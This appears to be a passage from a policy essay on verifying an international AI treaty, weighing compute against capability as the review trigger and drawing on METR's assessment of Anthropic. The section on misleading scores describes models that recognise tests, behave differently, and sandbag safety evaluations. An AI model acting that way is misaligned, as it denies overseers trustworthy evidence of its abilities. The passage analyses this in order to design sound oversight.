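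If a treaty had set a trigger at a twofold research speedup, eleven weeks of unusually good access would not have settled whether Anthropic had reached it. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Both statements fit the same estimate, but a treaty body that read only the public one would have had little reason to look further. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

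Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had changed its threshold for automated research since its previous report. A company may have good reasons to revise its own rules, but under a treaty only the parties should be able to change a trigger.

The public cannot properly check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outsiders can judge the evaluators too. Cotra also thinks developers' safety claims are still too vague to verify.

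The terms of access have since improved. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic has given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. A treaty would have to make such terms compulsory, since a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it.

Yearly visits would be too infrequent. UK AISI's cyber results cover 11 leading models released in the year to April 2026, almost one a month. The treaty body should test each model when its developer first puts it to serious use, including inside the company. It should also hold a broader consultation with each developer once a year about the developer's records and plans.

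### False reports and honest low scores

When a state reports too few chips, somebody has miscounted or lied, but a low test score can have several innocent explanations. A procedure for handling false reports therefore has to distinguish these from fraud.

Fraud would usually show up in the records. A developer might submit the wrong model, conceal a stronger one, or claim a budget of 30 million tokens when it had used three million. The treaty body could check the report against the logs, and any of these would be a breach whatever the true score was. A developer might also test honestly but badly. The IMF's capacity defence would excuse that, and the treaty could too, provided the developer gave the model to better evaluators.

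The model itself may also make a score misleading. Evaluators have found that some models recognise signs of a test and behave differently, and NAAIMES notes that a model may do so without mentioning it. UK AISI found that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, though at the time it had no evidence that they did so unprompted. According to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report points to evidence that some models have begun to underperform in safety tests. A company may then report a misleading score without anyone there lying or knowing the true one.

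It would make little sense to punish the state or to accept the low score. A high score is better evidence than a low one. If evaluators have ruled out leaked questions and cheating, solving a task shows that the model has the ability, but a model that fails might succeed with a better prompt, a larger budget or no sign that it was being tested. The treaty body could therefore certify that a model reaches at least a certain level, but could rarely certify that it stays below one.

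### Compute or capability as the trigger

The case for a capability trigger is that compute doesn't measure risk directly. Scher and Thiergart call the size of a training run only a proxy for risk, and the proxy gets worse as developers learn to do more with the same chips. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, in three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 8×10²⁴ today. METR's findings at Anthropic strengthen this argument. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration, so two states with equal numbers of chips could develop very different capabilities if only one had models that were good at research. Monitoring only chips under a treaty would not reveal that difference.

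Supporters of a compute trigger can accept all this and still argue that a treaty needs an enforceable figure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief points out that large amounts of compute are detectable, measurable and held by few companies, whereas even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models. Compute is also known in advance, so inspectors can stop a training run before it reaches a limit. Evaluators can only test a model that already exists, and by then someone may have copied it.

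Error ranges are also narrower for compute than for capability. Norvia's certified total ran from 468,000 to 572,000 H100-equivalents, so the top was about 1.2 times the bottom. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ran from 1.1 to 2.9, so the top was about 2.6 times the bottom. The comparison is loose because one figure is a stock and the other is a rate of progress, but METR had better access than a treaty body could expect in most countries.

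Compute should therefore remain the trigger, with capability as an additional ground for review. If two independent institutes found that a model exceeded an agreed capability level, for example in cyberattacks, the treaty body would review the state responsible even if the model's compute was far below the threshold. Inspectors would examine how the developer had trained the model and whether it had used undeclared chips. If they found only better training methods, the parties would have reason to lower the compute threshold for everyone.

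A low score should never move a state to a lower tier or excuse it from inspection. If it could, developers would gain from weak tests and from models that hid their abilities. Even under this rule, a developer could avoid a review by keeping its best model away from evaluators, so states above the compute threshold would have to submit their companies' internal models as well as those on sale. Below the threshold, the treaty body would depend mostly on public models, leaks and company advertising, and it could miss a small developer that kept a much more efficient method secret.
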